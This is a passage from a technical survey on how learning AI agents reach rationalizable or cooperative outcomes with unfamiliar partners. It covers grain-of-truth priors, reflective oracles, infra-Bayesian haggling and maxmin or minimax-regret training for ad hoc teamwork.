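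In the table, N is the number of agents, A is the number of actions each has, Δ is the margin by which an action must be dominated to count, and ε is the most any agent could gain by departing from the result. The amounts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Samples |
|---|---|
| Decide whether one given action is rationalizable | At least A^(N−1) / Δ² |
| Find one rationalizable joint action | LNA / Δ² |
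| Find a rationalizable coarse correlated equilibrium | LNA / Δ² + NA / ε² |
| Find a rationalizable correlated equilibrium | LNA / Δ² + NA² / min(ε², Δ²) |

The computation in the first row grows exponentially with the number of agents, because checking for dominance can require trying every combination of the others' actions. Training agents to choose rationalizable actions therefore takes far less computation than auditing an action afterward.

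These results apply to finite games in which all agents act once, at the same time. They also require all the agents to run the same algorithm on a schedule fixed in advance, in which one explores while the rest keep their behavior fixed. Agents from developers who have never been in contact have no such schedule. The method also does not prevent missed meetings. If it starts from (A, B) in the meeting game, Row's best reply is B and Column's is A, so one repetition returns (B, A), which is rationalizable but worth nothing to either agent.

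### Sequential games and function approximation

Most AI agents act over many steps and cannot store a separate value for every situation. They instead estimate values from features of the situation, as a neural network does, which is called function approximation. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends learning theory to many-step problems and to function approximation, but most of it is about reaching Nash equilibrium.

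*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies two agents with opposed interests that move through a finite set of situations without seeing each other's actions. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) covers games with a linear structure in a fixed set of features. The amount of training its algorithm needs to find an approximate Nash equilibrium grows with the number of features instead of the number of situations. It grows as the fourth power of the number of features and the sixth power of the length of the game. This setting excludes features that change during training, as a neural network's do.

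Two other papers come closer to rationalizability. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) studies agents that adjust their policies in the direction that most improves their payoff, which is roughly how developers train neural networks. For each round of elimination, it finds a function whose steady change shows that the agents are abandoning the eliminated actions. It also gives conditions for combining these functions into a single proof. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) offers a training method that searches for weaknesses in policies while requiring each policy to stay optimal against some possible partner, which is the definition of a justifiable policy. This requirement corresponds only to the first round of elimination, since the partner's policy need not be justifiable itself.

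Rationalizability is also harder to define in sequential games, because an agent needs a belief for every situation it might reach, including those it had considered impossible. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) shows that in one version of the procedure, a later round can rely on beliefs that were not among those justifying the earlier rounds.

### Small errors over several rounds

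A trained network at best gives approximate best replies, and small errors at one stage of elimination can block all the later stages. In the three-action game above, suppose the first agent still plays its dominated action 1 one time in twelve and otherwise plays action 2. This lowers its average payoff by only 1/12 per round. But the second agent then gets 1 from action 1 and 2 × 11/12 − 10 × 1/12 = 1 from action 2, so it can keep playing action 1. While it does, the first agent would lose 10 by trying action 3. Both agents are within 1/12 of a best reply, yet they average about 1.9 and 1 when they could get 3 each. With ten actions and the same penalty, an error of the same size would keep them at about 1.9 and 1 when they could get 10 each.

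Wang and colleagues prove that if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy, and ε is below Δ²/(24N²A), then each agent plays iteratively dominated actions with probability at most 2Lε/Δ. The bound includes the factor L because errors accumulate over rounds. In the three-action game, the condition requires ε to be below about 0.0003, whereas the failure just described requires an ε of about 0.08. Developers of large policies rarely know ε to anything like this precision. They can train a second policy to look for a better reply, but if it finds none, the search may have been too weak.

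### Situations and partners outside training

Training affects a policy's response to a situation only if the policy encounters that situation or one the network represents similarly. Suppose an agent that misses a meeting can wait, move to the other place or give up, and Row trained with a partner that always met it at A. Row's reward in training never depended on what it would do after a missed meeting. It might give up even if giving up is dominated, and its perfect training record would not reveal this. A rational agent in the same position would still choose a best reply to some belief.

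Agents that do optimize have a related problem in games with several moves, where they do not observe one another's full strategies. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) notes that their learning can settle on patterns that are not Nash equilibria. An agent in a self-confirming equilibrium is wrong only about the other agents, but a trained policy can also prescribe the wrong action in a situation that never arose in training. The linear program can detect this only if a tester puts the policy into such situations and knows the payoffs.

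A policy can also do badly when its partner behaves differently from the one it trained with. If Row trained with a Column that went to A 80% of the time, it learned to go to A. If it then meets a Column that goes to A 10% of the time, it averages 0.6 when it could have averaged 2.7. Going to A still passes the test, because a belief that Column goes there 80% of the time justifies it.

A poor training partner can also teach an agent an action that is justifiable but not rationalizable. In Calford's laboratory game, a Column trained with a Row that always played Safe would learn to play Right. But a Row that maximizes expected dollars never plays Safe, and Column does better with Left against Row's other actions. Training both agents together avoids this if each drops its dominated actions soon enough for the other to adapt.

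### Learning under ambiguity

None of these learning theorems covers agents that follow the maxmin rule. The work on self-confirming equilibrium includes ambiguity-averse agents, but it only identifies patterns that such agents would keep to and doesn't show that a learning algorithm leads them there. No result in this literature shows whether learners that apply maxmin to their experience end up choosing only actions that are rationalizable in Epstein's sense.

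The proofs do not carry over easily, because they compare actions by average payoff, and one of the two places always has a higher average payoff than Confirm. Ordinary training on reward therefore tends to remove Confirm if the policy tries both places often enough, even though a maxmin agent could justify it. A policy that still confirms after such training may have explored too little, like the maxmin agents that keep confirming forever.

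A developer could instead train a policy to maximize its lowest average reward across a set of partners. This objective scores a randomized policy before any draw. Training would therefore favour the hedge between A and B over Confirm, unless the policy had to commit to one place or a partner could predict the draw and exploit it.

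## Can learning agents cooperate when they have only partial models of one another?

The learning algorithms considered so far adjust to past payoffs. An agent that keeps meeting the same partner can also try to predict how the partner will respond to its current action, and cooperation often depends on such predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting dominates cooperating in a single round, but over many rounds an agent can gain by cooperating if that leads its partner to cooperate too.

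### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent can learn about its partner if its prior covers the policies the partner might follow. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that this works in infinitely repeated games if each agent's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Agents that play best replies to such beliefs learn to predict one another, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The true policy can start with a low probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on total prediction error that grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by that probability, so the bound is only twice as high for a policy that starts at one in a million as for one that starts at one in a thousand.

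*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every policy in the prior cooperates until a fixed round or until the other agent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One of these policies has no fixed round and defects only after the other agent does. Whatever probabilities an agent gives these policies, its best reply is to cooperate until it expects the other to defect soon, and then to defect first. This reply is also in the prior, so two such agents have a grain of truth about each other. They either always cooperate or, from some round on, always defect.

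The condition fails if we add tit-for-tat to the prior. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. An agent that suspects its partner of playing tit-for-tat might try cooperating again after both have defected, but no policy in the enlarged prior does that. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. When two equally complex agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, so they can't both meet this requirement.

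Adding the missing policy to the prior does not solve the problem, because it starts a loop that Meulemans and colleagues describe. Suppose Column's prior lacks Row's best reply, and Column adds it. This changes Column's belief, so Column's best reply may change too, perhaps to a policy that Row's prior lacks. If Row adds that policy, Row's best reply may change, and so on. The agents need a set of policies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

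In 1997, Nachbar proved one of several results showing that such sets are hard to find. Roughly, if the agents consider a rich enough set of policies, they cannot all learn to predict one another and also play best replies to their predictions. In matching pennies, for example, Row wins if two coins show the same side, and Column wins if they differ. Suppose neither agent randomizes and both play best replies to their predictions. If Row predicts Column correctly, Row wins every round. Column must then be predicting Row wrongly, because otherwise it would choose the opposite side.

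### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues constructed a large set of policies that contains best replies to its own members. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which could lead to a paradox. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. No fixed answer is correct. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

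With this oracle, an agent can choose between two actions, a and b, without having to simulate a partner that is simulating the agent. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2,

where V is the best expected payoff after taking an action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if a is better, no if b is better, and possibly at random if they tie. In matching pennies, the agents can now predict each other correctly, since each expects the other to show either side with probability 1/2.

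The resulting set contains every policy an ordinary computer program could follow, along with the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the set. Leike and colleagues thought it followed immediately that such agents converge to equilibrium in a known repeated game. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove this, and they supply a proof. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

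If the agents don't know the game, a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing which game they are playing. Row repeats heads, heads, tails, while Column always plays heads and wins one round in three. Column could win every round by playing the opposite of Row. But each agent's prior assigns a very high probability to never winning again if it departs from its pattern, so neither does. The maxmin agents that confirmed forever in the meeting game were stuck for a similar reason, although the agents here have precise beliefs.

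Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore enough to correct its prior. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing a near-best reply tends to 1 in any computable game, even one the agents don't know at the start.

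However, an equilibrium need not be cooperative. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

The construction is also far from practical. A program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a research post that develops an idea of the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, adds that there are enormously many possible oracles and that all the agents must use the same one. Two developers who have never been in contact have no obvious way to choose the same oracle.

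### Agents that predict themselves

So far, Row has had beliefs about Column but has treated its own policy only as something to choose. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses also cover their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" that includes the agent, the other agents and how they all learn. An agent's own actions are then evidence about what similar agents will do.

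Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If it infers that the copy will choose as it does, it expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of reasoning is rational. For agents that are part of the world they predict, Meulemans and colleagues favor inferring the copy's choice from the agent's own.

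They also argue that agents should expect some similarity to one another. A prior that gives more probability to universes with short descriptions also gives more to universes with similar agents, because one piece of code can describe several such agents. AI agents built on the same base model are an obvious example.

If these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be mistaken, and the agents reach an equilibrium based on their true similarity only under additional conditions. To provide the grain of truth, the paper replaces the reflective oracle with a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. No real system could run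 this predictor either, because its prior covers every computable universe.

Similarity is less useful in the meeting game. Suppose Row and Column are each certain that the other will do the mirror image of what they do. If Row goes to A, its favourite, Column goes to B, and if Row goes to B, Column goes to A. Row gets 0 either way, so it does best to choose Confirm and get 1. The reasoning that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore leads both agents to Confirm. No precise belief can justify that choice if Row's choice is not evidence about Column's. Both agents would do better by each tossing its own coin, for an average of 2.25 each.

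### Hypotheses that leave behaviour open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses all fail to describe the real world, as Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a belief set, so it can constrain some of the other agent's behaviour and leave the rest open.

"Column goes to A on weekdays" is a hypothesis of this kind. It is true whatever Column does at weekends, so Row can learn it even if Column's full policy is too complex for Row to represent. Row plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. If it must choose single actions, it goes to A on weekdays and confirms at weekends. Row may also have hypotheses that cover weekends, and it can give each hypothesis a prior probability.

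An agent that plans for the worst case also needs a way to update its beliefs without abandoning its plans, a problem discussed earlier for the maxmin rule. Aryal and colleagues explain the infra-Bayesian solution. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent records what it expected to earn there and adds this amount to its later calculations.

Ellsberg's urn shows how this works. Besides red's 1/3, let black have probability p and yellow 2/3 − p. A maxmin agent prefers a bet that pays 1 on "black or yellow" to the same bet on "red or yellow". Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow and may still switch from black to red. If it just updated each distribution separately, it would switch to red, which now has a chance of at least 1/3 while black might have none. The infra-Bayesian agent instead adds the 2/3 − p that it expected to win from yellow. Betting on black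 is then worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3, and betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p), which may be as low as 1/3. The agent keeps to its plan. (A final rescaling does not change this ranking.)

### How haggling works

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* applies these ideas to repeated games. Each agent sees the others' actions and knows its own payoffs but may not know theirs. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight.

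Each hypothesis is a machine with a limited number of states. For every state and every action the agent might take, the machine lists the actions the other agent might take in that round and gives the next state. The machine for tit-for-tat allows only one action at a time, while another machine has a single state and allows every action. Each agent's hypotheses include this second machine, so at least one always fits the evidence. Because the machines list possible actions without probabilities, they cannot exactly describe a partner that defects at random one time in ten.

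The value of a hypothesis is the average payoff that an agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. In the meeting game, "Column always goes to A" is worth 6 to Row and "Column always goes to B" is worth 3. The hypothesis that allows everything is worth 1, because Row can always confirm. Each agent then follows these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with what has happened so far.
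2. Find the remaining hypotheses with the highest value.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to their prior weights.
4. Follow the policy that does best in that hypothesis's worst case.
5. When the other agent does something the hypothesis doesn't allow, return to step 1.

The agent therefore assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but chooses among hypotheses optimistically. A maxmin Row with a completely open belief set confirms from the start, whereas a haggling Row confirms only after its more favourable hypotheses have failed.

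### The payoff guarantee

The post proves a guarantee for a single agent. If the agent gives positive prior weight to a true hypothesis and is sufficiently patient, its average payoff will be at least that hypothesis's value, minus an arbitrarily small amount.

The proof uses the fact that a true hypothesis never conflicts with the evidence, so the agent never follows a hypothesis with a lower value. A false hypothesis can do little harm before the agent discards it. Whenever the machine returns to an earlier state, the agent's average payoff since then must be about as high as the hypothesis promised, because the other agent could repeat the same sequence forever without contradicting the hypothesis. The agent can fall clearly short only in the rounds outside such loops, and their number is limited. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the total shortfall is at most

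3(1 − γ) · H · N² · R,

where H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between two payoffs. This bound can be very loose. With 100 hypotheses of up to five states each and the payoffs of the meeting game, it falls below 0.05 only if γ is so close to 1 that the agent in effect looks about 900,000 rounds ahead.

The guarantee also requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning the agent can always return to the starting state. Otherwise, testing one hypothesis could permanently prevent the agent from doing well if another is true.

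For two haggling agents, the guarantee may be weak. Each agent keeps changing its policy as it discards hypotheses, so the only true hypothesis on the other's list may be the one that allows everything. Under that hypothesis, the most an agent can guarantee itself in the prisoner's dilemma is a payoff of 1, by always defecting. The proof therefore doesn't establish that haggling agents cooperate.

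### Lowering demands in the prisoner's dilemma

The post describes informally how two haggling agents would play. Each begins with the hypothesis that the other will let itself be exploited, which would be worth 3 to the exploiter. Both therefore defect, and both hypotheses fail. The agents then try slightly less rewarding hypotheses, such as one in which the other agent accepts exploitation in most rounds if the first cooperates in a few. These fail too, and both agents keep lowering their demands until some pattern of play could satisfy both. Where they stop depends on how many ambitious hypotheses each has.

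| Agent 1's supply of ambitious hypotheses | Likely pattern | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to agent 2's | Both cooperate in most rounds | About 2 each |
| Slightly smaller | Both cooperate in some rounds, and only agent 1 cooperates in the rest | 1.8 and 2.1, for example, if both cooperate 90% of the time |
| Much smaller | Both defect or, less probably, agent 2 exploits agent 1 half the time | 1 each, or 1 and 2.5 |

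Agents with compatible demands may still fail to cooperate, because they have already discarded many simple hypotheses about each other. For example, the hypothesis that the other agent plays tit-for-tat predicts cooperation in the first round, so a defection in that round rules it out permanently. By the time both agents would accept 2, they may have few simple hypotheses left under which they would get it.

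Password hypotheses solve this problem. For example, an agent might hypothesize that its partner may do anything until the agent plays the password "cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate", after which the partner will cooperate for as long as the agent does. The partner's early defections don't contradict this hypothesis, because it makes no prediction until the agent has played the password. An agent can have a separate hypothesis for every possible password.

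Neither agent knows the other's passwords or reacts to them; the passwords affect only when each agent starts to cooperate. If both agents happen to finish a password in the same round, each starts to cooperate, sees the other doing so, and has no reason to stop. If only one agent finishes, it sees the other defect next, which rules out its hypothesis, and it tries another password.

The post argues that the agents will probably finish a password at the same time eventually. Suppose hypotheses can have up to 20 states and each agent picks a password hypothesis at least one time in ten. Each agent then tries a new password roughly every 200 rounds, so the two agents have about 200², or 40,000, combined positions. With two actions there are about 2²⁰ passwords, or just over a million. If the passwords vary enough in length, the agents should finish one together before they run out of passwords.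 But this argument applies to games with a single efficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents may have used up some of their passwords by accident before their demands become compatible, and the patterns they expect after the password must also line up.

The post also discusses two friends who prefer different pubs but would rather meet than drink alone. This is the meeting game without Confirm. According to the post, haggling agents can be expected to meet sometimes at one pub and sometimes at the other. If Row and Column split their meetings equally between A and B, each would average 4.5 without a shared coin, the same as with one.

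Once the agents' behavior has settled into a pattern, each is playing a best reply to a hypothesis that fits everything it has seen, much as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The joint action is justified in this sense even if each agent is wrong about what the other would do after a departure from the pattern.

### What remains a conjecture

The post conjectures that haggling between two agents always ends either in a nearly efficient outcome or with one agent playing a strategy that secures its guaranteed payoff while the other plays a best reply. With more agents, efficiency is less likely. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their requests at about the same rate, Alice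 and Bob reach 2 together and stop, though all three would be better off with 3, 3 and 1.

In another example, each of three agents names a partner. If two agents name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets 0. If no two agents name each other, all three get 1/3. Haggling agents start by demanding 5/12 and keep trying until two of them pair up. Each agent has a two-thirds chance of being in the pair, so its expected payoff is 5/18 (about 0.28), less than the 1/3 it would get if nobody tried to pair up.

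Kosoy, who supervised the work, admits to being "hardly impartial" in a review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*. Kosoy calls the idea potentially important for understanding how several agents interact, but describes the argument for convergence as informal and says "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". Kosoy proposes two ways to complete the theory. Researchers could make this kind of outcome a design goal and find efficient algorithms that achieve it, or they could show that it follows from requirements that any good single agent should meet, so developers would not have to design for it separately.

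### Experiments without other learners

Aryal and colleagues tested infra-Bayesian agents on problems in which each round is a separate choice. They first checked the program on four problems with two options, where each option paid 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. When the infra-Bayesian agent had a single precise belief, its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

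In the next test, the probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per round than the first option would, whereas always choosing the first could earn 0.5 less than the second. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case. According to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option.

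A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent may also take a second box that always contains 1. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly above and below this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test did not involve learning.

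The most informative test had two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a "risky" world, the option with the 0.7 probability also sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret is the total expected shortfall from the best policy.

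| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. But that prior was extremely wrong. The regret figures imply that in a risky world the trapped option causes a catastrophe about once in 100 choices, for an average loss of about 10 per choice. In a safe world it pays only 0.4 more than the other option, so a Bayesian agent would avoid it if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case planning protects against a badly mistaken prior, but a moderately cautious prior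 would also have protected the agent.

None of these experiments includes another learning agent. The predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's policy, but by a fixed rule. The program also cannot plan over several steps, so it could not run the haggling algorithm, whose hypotheses depend on what has already happened.

### Caution, priors and irreversible moves

Worst-case planning can be overly cautious. In the mostly safe worlds of the last experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about as much as it would have by always choosing the worse option. Adding more specific hypotheses can reduce this loss. If one hypothesis leaves part of a partner's behaviour open and another predicts it, the agent can occasionally act on the prediction and stop if it keeps losing.

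Haggling goes further by starting with the most favourable hypothesis, but this makes it less safe. In the experiment with the trapped option, an agent that started this way would assume the world was safe and choose that option.

The outcome of haggling also depends heavily on the agents' priors. If both priors favour simple hypotheses, the agents would tend to settle on simple patterns, which could help them coordinate. But this dependence also gives developers a reason to make their agents stubborn. Suppose Row always goes to A. If Column is patient and has "Row always goes to A" among its hypotheses, the payoff guarantee ensures that Column averages at least about 3. Column can get that much only by joining Row at A in nearly every round, which gives Row about 6. If both developers build stubborn agents, the agents may take much longer to reach compatible demands, or they may keep failing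 to meet.

Irreversible moves are a more basic problem. Suppose a haggling agent meets a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The agent opens by defecting, so it gets at most 1 per round from then on instead of the 2 it could have had. Under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian agents can cooperate indefinitely when their priors consist of such unforgiving policies. Those agents know that a defection would be punished forever, while haggling relies on being able to try a hypothesis and recover if it fails. The same difficulty arises outside games whenever an agent's first attempt can lose a customer or break a contract.

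Haggling also requires the same agents to keep meeting. The post suggests studying populations in which each agent meets new partners every round but can see their internal state, including their history. Two agents that find a cooperative pattern cannot continue it together in this setting, and according to the post, reaching efficient outcomes would require a new idea.

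## How do AI agents fare with partners whose policies they do not know?

The haggling agents are given a list of hypotheses at the start. In practice, an agent has to build its own belief set, usually from a record of what partners have done or from partners it has trained with.

### From observed moves to a belief set

Suppose Row has seen 20 of Column's moves in the meeting game, 8 to A and 12 to B, and knows that Column never confirms. If each move is an independent draw with a fixed chance of A, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 0.191 to 0.639. Over this interval, the lowest expected payoff is 6 × 0.191 = 1.15 for going to A and 3 × (1 − 0.639) = 1.08 for going to B. Both are higher than the payoff of 1 from confirming, so a maxmin Row goes to A.

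Row could build its belief set from the same 20 moves in other ways, and they lead to different choices.

| How Row builds the range | Chance that Column goes to A | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.19 to 0.64 | 1.15 | 1.08 | A |
| 99% confidence interval | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Confirm |
| Distance of 0.25 around the observed share | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.05 | B |
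| All priors over two candidate policies | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Confirm |

The third method takes the observed share, 0.4, and allows for an error of up to some radius on either side. Row goes to A if the radius is below 0.2, goes to B if it is between 0.2 and about 0.27, and confirms if it is larger. Row cannot determine from the 20 moves which radius or confidence level to use, so the developer who sets that number in effect chooses Row's action.

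The last row uses the two candidate policies from Row's original belief. If Row allows every prior over this pool, it learns nothing from the 20 moves. A prior that assigns probability 1 to one policy still does so after any evidence that policy could have produced, so the range never narrows. Row also fails to notice that the pool is wrong, although a count as extreme as 8 in 20 has a probability below 1 in 1,000 under either policy. To notice this, Row would need a separate rule for discarding policies that fit the evidence badly, which here would discard both.

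Conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds how often the next observation will break a pattern, can be used without a model of how Column chooses. It assumes only that the moves are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same moves is equally likely. The chance that Column goes to A 20 times and then does something else is at most 1/21, because the one exception is equally likely to come in any of the 21 games. But this bound applies to the whole run of 21 games before it starts. It doesn't guarantee a 20/21 probability that a partner that has already gone to A 20 times will go there again.

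### When the partner adapts

All these guarantees fail if Column's behaviour changes. If Column went to A in the first 8 games and to B in the last 12, the count and the interval would be the same as before, but Row would probably miss Column by going to A. Row could use only recent moves, but the interval would then be wider.

A partner that knows Row's method can also exploit it. If Column visits A 7 times instead of 8, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.59. The worst-case value of A then falls to 0.92 and that of B rises to 1.22, so Row goes to B, which Column prefers.

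Even a partner with no such plan may respond to what Row does. While Row confirms, Column gets 2 at either place and has no reason to favour one. If Row collects its 20 moves in this period and then starts going to A, Column gains a reason to go there too. This change helps Row, but the interval did not predict it because it describes only Column's moves under Row's old behaviour. One way to predict Column's response to new behaviour is to put whole policies in the belief set, including policies that react to Row's moves.

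### Training for a pool of partners

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between agents that have not coordinated in advance. A common method is to train one policy with a pool of partners, picking each equally often. The resulting policy is a best reply to the precise belief that all the partners are equally likely. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) replaces this belief with the set of all distributions over the pool.

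Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the partners with which the policy scores badly, then adjusts the policy to score better under the new weights. Because the worst distribution can put all its weight on the worst partner, the algorithm aims for the policy whose score with its worst partner is highest. A second version minimizes the policy's largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score with a partner and the policy's own score with that partner.

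The two versions can produce different policies. Suppose Row trains with one Column that always goes to A and another that always goes to B, and cannot tell them apart. Maxmin training leads Row to the familiar hedge of choosing A with probability 1/3, which averages 2 with either partner. Minimax-regret training leads Row to choose A with probability 2/3, which averages 4 with the partner at A and 1 with the partner at B. Each average is 2 below the best possible score with that partner, whereas the hedge falls 4 short with the partner at A.

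Maxmin training can stall if the pool contains a broken partner with which every policy scores zero, because all policies then have the same worst case. Such a partner does not affect regret training, because no policy scores less with it than the best reply would. However, measuring regret requires a best reply to every partner, and finding each one can take a separate training run.

Villin and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. One was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The pool had nine policies, including always defecting, tit-for-tat and cooperating until the other defects. The test partners were 512 random policies whose chance of cooperating in any situation differed by less than 0.25 from that of some policy in the pool.

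The other task, Collaborative Cooking, comes from Melting Pot, a set of test environments for groups of agents. Two cooks who each see only part of a kitchen must deliver tomato soup without blocking each other, and both get 20 points per delivery. The training pool had ten neural-network policies that differed in how much weight they gave the other cook's reward and in how loss-averse they were. The test pool came from the same procedure with a different random seed.

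The table gives the scores with test partners. One of the baselines trained with earlier versions of itself, and another only with current copies.

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
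| Pool, equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Earlier versions of itself | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
| Current copies of itself | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the dilemma, the maxmin policy mostly defects, because its worst partner always defects. This secures 3 points over three rounds. Its regret of 9 is the difference between the 12 points it would earn by cooperating throughout with a copy of itself and the 3 it would earn by defecting throughout. Training concentrated so heavily on the defector that the policy never learned what to do with a cooperative partner. Villin and colleagues note that another policy could probably do just as well in the worst case and better in other cases.

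The cooking scores are harder to interpret. Training with equal weights is meant to maximize the average score with the *training* partners, yet it averaged 209.7 with them, against 266.9 for maxmin. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the weights works like a curriculum and speeds up learning, so some of maxmin's advantage may come from faster learning rather than from caution. The regret-trained policy had lower regret with test partners, but the difference is well within the variation between the three training runs. On Melting Pot's own test scenarios, maxmin had the lower regret, 118 against 187.

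### Partners outside the pool

Maxmin's worst score in the kitchen fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the test partners, even though the same procedure produced both groups. A partner from another developer could differ from the training partners much more than the test partners did.

Villin and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Suppose every real partner is within a distance ε of some partner in the pool, where distance is the total difference in action probabilities in the situation where the two differ most. The worst case with real partners is then lower than the worst case in training by less than

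ε · T² · M / 2,

where T is the number of rounds and M the largest reward in a round. The limit for regret is twice as large. In the dilemma, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and M is 5, so the worst case could fall by up to 11.25. Since the training guarantee was only 3, the bound says nothing here. It would become informative only if the partners' chances of cooperating differed by less than about 0.07.

The maxmin policy kept its worst case of 3.00 in the test because an agent that always defects gets at least 1 per round against any partner, inside the pool or outside it. Cooking has no equally safe action, because a cook blocked by the other cannot deliver soup alone.

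### Does sensitivity to ambiguity survive selection?

Evolutionary simulations show which decision rule spreads when agents with different rules keep meeting one another, whereas training selects the policy that does best with a pool. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) placed about 200 agents on a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem came with a random belief set. Agents that followed maxmin or minimax regret used the whole set, while agents that maximized expected payoff each drew one distribution from it at random. After every 50 rounds, new agents replaced the worst-scoring 10%, and each rule's total payoff determined its share of the newcomers. The simulations ran for up to 500 such generations, with 100 runs per setting.

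| Type of problem | Rules that did best |
|---|---|
| Decisions with no other agent | Minimax regret with 3 actions, expected payoff with 5 or 7 |
| Random symmetric games | About equal with 3 actions, expected payoff with 7 |
| Coordination games | Maxmin or minimax regret, which always took over |

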